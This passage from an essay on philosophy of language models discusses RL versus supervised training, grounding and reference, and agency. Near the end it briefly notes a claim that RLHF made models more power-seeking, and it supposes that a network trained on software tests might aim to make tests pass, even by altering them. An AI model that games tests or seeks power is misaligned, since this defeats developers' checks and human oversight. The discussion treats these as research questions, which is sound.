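Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and a larger model may already have the abilities that RL seems to add to a small one. The evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Composition-RL* (2026), RL on pairs of linked problems improved accuracy on chains of three problems for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The largest model reached 78 per cent, compared with 58 per cent after RL on ordinary problems. Since it could already solve many of the chains without training on linked problems, the result shows that RL improved composition, but not that it enabled the model to solve such chains for the first time.

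In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that RL maintained models' skill at combining simple operations into programs but did not extend it to greater depth. The models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, learned the skill from a handful of SFT examples that no shorter program could reproduce, but not from ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts. The RL result conflicts with those of Yuan and Zhang and their colleagues, and no experiment has yet explained why.

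In *Ring-Zero*, the study at the largest scale, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model. They describe an early phase in which the model came to solve a wider range of mathematics problems, followed by a longer one in which it became more reliable within that range. They attribute the early phase to RL unlocking "dormant pathways", so they do not treat the wider range as proof that the abilities were new.

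In invented tasks, researchers know which parts a solution needs and can check every step. But these tasks make composition unusually easy to learn, because the parts are few and fit together in the same way each time. A mathematical proof can be broken into steps in many ways, and some steps may be ideas that nobody has practised.

No finite number of failed attempts can prove that the original model lacked an ability. The 32 hardest problems in the rewriting experiment produced no success in 32,768 attempts, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 11,000. An RL run can draw more samples than that, but someone who wanted an answer from the original model could not have got one with any reasonable amount of compute.

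### When a combination counts as new

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that RL only rearranged old skills. But if rearranging old skills never counts as gaining a new ability, a student who knows the rules of algebra learns nothing new by learning to solve quadratic equations. Counting every new combination as a new ability is too generous, since almost every sentence a model writes is a new combination of words.

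A more useful test is whether the model has learned a procedure that works on parts and arrangements it did not practise. Yuan and colleagues' model partly passes, because it composed functions that its RL problems had left out and nested them more than two deep. But its accuracy fell quickly with depth, so the procedure was far from general. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similarly mixed results in Countdown. They drew each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced solutions with tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, and remained weak on trees with most of the operations in the right-hand branch.

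By this test, RL can add abilities. There is much weaker evidence that it can add strategies that are not built from practised parts, since the models in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* mostly failed when they needed such a strategy.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues say their results conflict with those of Yue and colleagues because pre-training had already covered ordinary mathematics, so RL had no room to improve pass@k. This is probably only part of the answer. The base model failed to solve about a third of Yue and colleagues' training problems in 256 attempts each, so there was some room to improve, yet RL lowered pass@256.

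The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if RL has two opposing effects. It concentrates probability on solutions the model already produces, which makes some rare solutions even rarer. It also strengthens steps and procedures that other problems share, which can let the model solve new problems. In the invented tasks, a problem with 16 operations needs the same skills as one with 12, so progress on the shorter problem helps directly with the longer one. Competition problems have less in common, so solving the easier ones more reliably may not help much with the rest. On this account, RL extends what a model can do when the model has the necessary skills, sometimes succeeds at a related task, and trains on problems that lead from that task to the new one.

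SFT can also add new abilities. In Qu's experiment, the Qwen3 model that knew both operations never combined them successfully, and RL left its accuracy at zero. SFT on 300 mixed examples raised its single-attempt accuracy to 75 per cent, and RL then raised it to 99 per cent.

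## Understanding, reference and goals

A model could have every ability discussed so far without its words being about anything and without pursuing any goal. Some philosophers think that reference and goals depend partly on the training signal, so a model that has only learned to predict text may lack one or the other, and later training can change that. These arguments depend more on a difference in kind than the arguments about ability do, because they concern what the training signal selects for.

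### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker uses the expression to convey. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so a system trained only on a corpus has access to only one side of the relation.

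Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller expect it to fail when someone asks, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and therefore suppose that the islanders never notice the switch. Many people would still say that the octopus's signals mean nothing in themselves, but this version of the argument no longer predicts any failure, so no benchmark could settle it.

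Bender and Koller limit their claim to training on form alone. They allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, as far as those data represent the speaker's intent. For example, they accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from code with unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. RLVR on code comes close to this, since a program runs the tests and the results change the network's weights. RLHF also goes beyond form by adding people's judgements of whether a reply gave them what they wanted. The argument therefore doesn't rule out meaning in a model that has had either kind of training.

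*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the stricter view that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models lack the necessary intentions. An expression such as "bank" can mean different things on different occasions, and the paper argues that only the speaker's intentions determine which meaning applies. On this view, feedback could give a model's words meaning only by giving the model those intentions.

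### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière set communicative intent aside and ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret them. The question goes back to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will find only more symbols when they look one up. A language model that has only seen text seems to be in the same position, even though it computes with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols.

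Their answer draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of carrying information about edges in a scene, and it misrepresents the scene if it occurs when no edge is there.

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, and if selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information.
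2. A language model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
3. Next-token prediction keeps a state only because it helps to predict text.
4. RLHF can keep a state because it helps to produce true answers.
5. So RLHF can give a model states that represent the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything, since a group of neurons can represent an edge without understanding edges. Their conclusion also doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the model's function is to produce true answers, a false answer is a failure by that standard.

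They defend the second premise by comparing models with people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but can talk about it because they have heard or read about it. A model's link to uranium is indirect in the same way, although a model trained on text depends on indirect links for everything.

The account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are not enough. In SayCan, a robotics project, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. They think the states can acquire new functions in more recent systems, which train the network on physical tasks.

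### Whether feedback selects for truth

Raters judge a reply by what they believe or can look up, so the fourth premise holds only as far as they are right. Suppose raters are right about 90 per cent of factual questions and always prefer the answer they believe. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 90 per cent of the time, while a model that always gives the answer they believe wins it every time. The two models differ only on the questions raters get wrong, where the feedback favours the second. By the teleosemantic test, the second model's states would have the function of tracking what raters believe.

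Philosophers have long debated how precisely a theory of this kind can specify what a state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided when the theory is meant for scientific explanation. Their view is reasonable where raters are well informed, because the raters' beliefs about uranium ultimately depend on facts about uranium. But where raters are wrong, the two models give different answers, so the distinction matters in practice.

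After RLHF, GPT-4 improved on TruthfulQA, the test of familiar falsehoods. This improvement gives the fourth premise some support, because something in that training evidently favoured true answers over common ones. However, training that favoured what careful raters believe would have produced the same result, because careful raters know that those familiar claims are false.

Verifiable rewards make a better case than the human feedback that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss. Whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so training on code with these rewards can select for states that track what programs do. But programs are only a small part of the world, and the argument doesn't extend to questions about elections or diseases. When answers are checked against a key, the score again depends on what the person who wrote the key believed.

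### Whether prediction selects only for text

Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves doubt the third premise in some cases. People can state the same fact in many ways, and a network with limited capacity can save space by storing the fact once. Suppose a corpus expresses 1,000 facts in 50 ways each. Memorising every sentence takes 50,000 entries, while storing the facts and the phrasings separately takes 1,050. Prediction then favours states that track the facts, because tracking them is an efficient way to predict the text.

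Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, which learned to track the board from transcripts of moves. They make the claim only tentatively for ordinary text, which has fewer strict rules. But they also describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. After seeing a few colour words paired with their RGB codes (the numbers that specify colours on a screen), GPT-3 did well at producing codes for other colour words. This suggests that its internal arrangement of colours resembled the real one.

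Next-token training keeps an internal state of the network only if it helps to predict what people wrote. If 70 per cent of the texts on some question repeat the same mistake, a state that tracks the mistake predicts better than one that tracks the fact. Pre-training therefore selects for truth only to the extent that the writers were right, and RLHF depends on its raters in the same way. RLHF still has an advantage, because developers can ask raters to judge accuracy, while most writers of web text also had other aims.

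Curated transcripts fall in between. A curator who deletes false answers makes the ordinary next-token loss depend on truth, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that instruction tuning alone might give a model's states functions that concern the world. On this argument, the stages of training differ in how reliably they select for truth, and the third and fourth premises differ in degree. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), claims only that language models can meet both conditions and does not treat RLHF as essential.

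Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a post on the Brains Blog, where a commenter objects that a thermometer's reading correlates with the temperature without any understanding. But the argument requires selection as well as correlation, and it is not about understanding. Another commenter gives an example that is harder to dismiss. Engineers tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, which seems to meet both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents, say, the temperature of a tank, but then meeting their conditions would be little evidence of a mind.

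### Inherited reference

On another account, a model's words refer without any post-training. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because someone gave the person that name and others passed it on, even if later speakers know almost nothing about the person. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, attributes a view of this kind to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, among others. On this view, a model that learned the word "Paris" from people's writing acquired it as later speakers do, so its word refers to Paris. By the same reasoning, the octopus can refer to coconuts.

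Søgaard finds this too permissive as an account of understanding. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. He also imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors, and the other on a link between Benny and doors. One seems to understand the sentence better, even though both have the same connection to the text.

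These are good objections to treating inherited reference as understanding. They are weaker objections to the claim that the words refer, because people also refer to things they barely understand. This account therefore separates reference from understanding, and it gives no reason to deny that a base model's words refer or to think that the model knows what it is talking about.

Søgaard also objects to the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose a base model already performs so well that fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. The base model and the chatbot are then identical, but only the chatbot has the history that is supposed to provide reference. Søgaard considers it absurd to conclude that, if people copied both models many times, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, even though nobody could tell them apart by inspecting them.

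A defender could reply that the chatbot's states, unlike the base model's, survived a test. But feedback that scores responses without ever favouring one over another has not selected anything. The objection returns if the feedback causes even a tiny update, because Søgaard can then ask why changing one weight in its hundredth decimal place should make the chatbot's states refer.

Someone who thinks that function depends on history can accept the result. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money, even if nobody can detect it. But two identical models behave identically, so a kind of reference that only one of them has cannot explain any difference in their performance. A critic who argues that models fail at some task *because* they lack reference therefore needs an account of reference that does not depend on history alone.

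Søgaard instead looks for reference partly in a model's internal structure. Researchers have found that the arrangement of words in a language model's vector space resembles the arrangement in models of other languages and in models trained on images. The match is close enough to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated text. Base models have both internal structure and external history, and Søgaard concludes that both contribute to reference, with structure mattering more for words such as "red" and history more for proper names.

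### Learning outputs for their effects

Sutton complains that predicting tokens is not a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) makes a related argument in philosophy. It claims that systems trained by RL are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning are not. Butlin is concerned with minimal agency, the least that separates an agent from something that only has a function, such as a heart.

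Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which an agent learns to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something about its environment. By this standard, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an agent, but so is AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels images. Butlin doubts that labelling images makes a network an agent, so he adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it favours outputs because of what they make possible later.

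He illustrates this with Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value Q of taking an action a in a situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a drawer gives a system a key but no reward, and that using the key earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update removes the whole error. The first time the system uses the key, the estimate for that action rises to 10. The next time it opens the drawer, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the drawer rises to 9. The system will now open the drawer even if another action would earn 5 points at once and end the game.

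In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the right output for the current input, and the output has no effect on the next input. Butlin applies this to language models trained only on next-token prediction. When these models generate text, their own tokens become part of the input. During training, however, the next input always came from the true text, so they could not learn to choose a token for its effect on what came next. Butlin concludes that they are not agents.

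A supervised network could copy an RL system's behaviour exactly, but Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent. The RL system learned each action because of its expected effects. Those effects explain the copy's behaviour only indirectly, because its training data came from the RL system. This view has odd results for current models. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, which had been through large-scale RL. QwQ-32B could count as an agent and the small model as a mimic, even on problems where they wrote the same solution. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on records of experiments would also be a mimic, although it ran experiments in new systems and acted on the results.

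Butlin's distinction also doesn't match the difference between the two loss formulas. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a long task many times, keeps the successful attempts and trains on them with the SFT loss. An early action then becomes more likely because it led to success later, as Butlin requires. With fresh samples and a right-or-wrong score, this training has the same average gradient as RL, apart from how it weights the tasks. On his account, agency depends on whether the outcomes of the system's own actions determine what it learns.

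### Single replies and long tasks

In ordinary RLHF, the model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets a score. If the whole reply counts as one action, this is a bandit problem, in which the system learns which action scores highest but its choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents.

If each token counts as an action, the conclusion changes. Every token alters the text that the model reads next, and the score arrives only at the end, so an opening can become more likely because it tends to lead to a good ending. Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency, even though that method records only the total reward that followed each action. But the mathematics of a policy gradient fits both descriptions equally well, because a reply's log-probability is the sum of its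 tokens' log-probabilities, and multiplying either by the score gives the same update. Single-reply RLHF is therefore a poor basis for a sharp distinction, since the same training run is a bandit problem or a series of actions depending on how we divide the output.

The difference is clearer over a whole conversation. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and raters score a direct answer 0.6 on average and a clarifying question 0.4. Once the user has replied to the question, the model can write an answer that scores 0.9. RL on single replies teaches the model to answer directly, but RL that scores the final answer and credits all the model's replies in the conversation teaches it to ask first, because asking leads to the higher score.

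Tool use fits Butlin's account best. An agent that edits a program and runs its tests changes the files it will read next, and a score at the end of the task reinforces the early steps that made success possible. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments with searches that depended on earlier ones, RL rewarded the first search for making the second possible, while SFT trained the model to produce the same kind of search as the correct output for that prompt. The RL model did better, but the two models also trained on searches from different sources, so the result doesn't show that sensitivity to later effects explains the RL model's advantage.

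Butlin returned to language models in *The agency in language agents*, a paper on systems that combine a language model with other components, such as a memory. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that such systems are agents, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. Butlin considers language models without fine-tuning a borderline case of agency, whose status depends on how systematically they learn from the text in their context. In Butlin's view, RLHF makes a chatbot sensitive to the later effects of its tokens, but only within a single reply. Butlin finds the strongest case for agency in Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts at a task, writes down what went wrong and uses these notes in the next attempt.

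Reflexion learns without changing the language model's weights. If it is an agent, RL on the network is not necessary for agency, because the surrounding software can supply the learning. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers first train a model to predict text and then adapt it for control by adding tools and other software. It suggests that in brains, by contrast, prediction is a by-product of control. The agent in an AI system may then be the network and software together rather than the network alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about reference, asking whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole loop of tool use.

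In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that an RL system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can act for reasons, which is more than minimal agency. A network trained on dialogues is a model of how people respond. As Butlin noted in 2022, a chatbot could use such predictions to choose what to say if it could also judge which future states of the conversation were better. Pre-training would then provide the ability to predict those states, while RL or another method would provide the ability to evaluate them.

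### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, warns against drawing conclusions from the field's vocabulary. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, he compares researchers who call every RL-trained network an agent to a detective who calls one of the suspects "criminal" before investigating. Researchers were using the word by 1995, well before modern deep learning, and their choice was not based on evidence of planning or goals inside such networks. Turner prefers "policy", which means only that the system assigns probabilities to outputs.

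He also prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests something the network seeks. In a policy gradient, the score multiplies the update and so affects which outputs become more likely. The network need not represent the score, which doesn't appear in its input unless a developer puts it there.

The earlier example with three answers supports this point, because the expected RL update there was a smaller version of the SFT update. A developer who scaled down the SFT step to match would get the same weights from either method, so it would make no sense to say that only the RL-trained copy wanted reward. The two methods usually produce different networks over many questions and steps, but then the evidence for a goal has to come from how those networks differ.

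Turner accepts that RL may produce goal-directed networks. As weak evidence, he cites researchers' use of RL for games and robotics, where action over time matters, and the fact that on-policy training lets a policy's behaviour shape its later training data. He also mentions a study that claimed RLHF made models more inclined to seek power, though he had only skimmed it. He leans towards thinking that RL can combine abilities from pre-training into the pursuit of goals, but warns that a model trained only to predict text could also seek power.

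A commenter on his post gives a better reason to expect a difference. Next-token training checks every output against a target, which leaves little room for internal goals that extend beyond the next prediction. A score at the end of a long task does not specify the intermediate steps, and a network that represents its goal may find the right steps more easily. This hypothesis about sparse feedback is plausible, and it applies more to long tool-using tasks than to single replies.

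Turner and Butlin are mostly answering different questions. Turner asks whether a network plans or represents a goal, while Butlin asks by what standard we can judge its outputs, and he says his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A network trained to pass software tests has a goal in Butlin's sense, since passing the tests explains why its outputs became more likely, but it might still be a collection of habits. If it does represent a goal, that goal could be writing correct programs or getting the tests to pass. Both goals would have earned the same score throughout training if the tests passed exactly when the program was correct. Researchers would have to give the network a chance to alter the tests, or examine its internal states, to find out which goal it had learned.

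### If the difference is one of degree

The claim that models can refer does not depend on post-training differing in kind from next-token prediction, since the arguments from inherited reference and from structure also apply to base models. Post-training can still strengthen the case that a model's states have the function of tracking truth when the feedback depends on checking facts. How much it helps varies by subject, and a well-chosen corpus can help more. For example, the case for representing medical facts may be weaker for a chatbot whose raters could not check medical claims than for a base model trained on carefully reviewed textbooks.

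Bender and Koller's conclusion also still holds for systems trained on form alone, as they stated it. But it covers few of the models that people use, and perhaps not even all current base models, whose training data can include program outputs and checked solutions. Whether these additions supply enough communicative intent depends on how much they reveal about it, which is how Bender and Koller framed the exception.

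Agency can also be a matter of degree, and Butlin says that RL systems become agents gradually as learning explains more of their outputs. One could measure it by how many steps ahead training assigned credit and how much the environment responded to the model's actions. By that measure, RL on single replies is close to supervised learning, while RL on long software tasks is far from it. The K2-Horizon flagship went through RL in several domains, then merging, then SFT, so it has no single place on the scale because different parts of its behaviour have different training histories.

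The claim that RL makes a model an agent and SFT cannot does not hold. We also cannot infer what a model wants from the name of its training method. This rules out concluding that a model has no goals just because it began as a next-token predictor, or that it has them just because it was later trained with RL.
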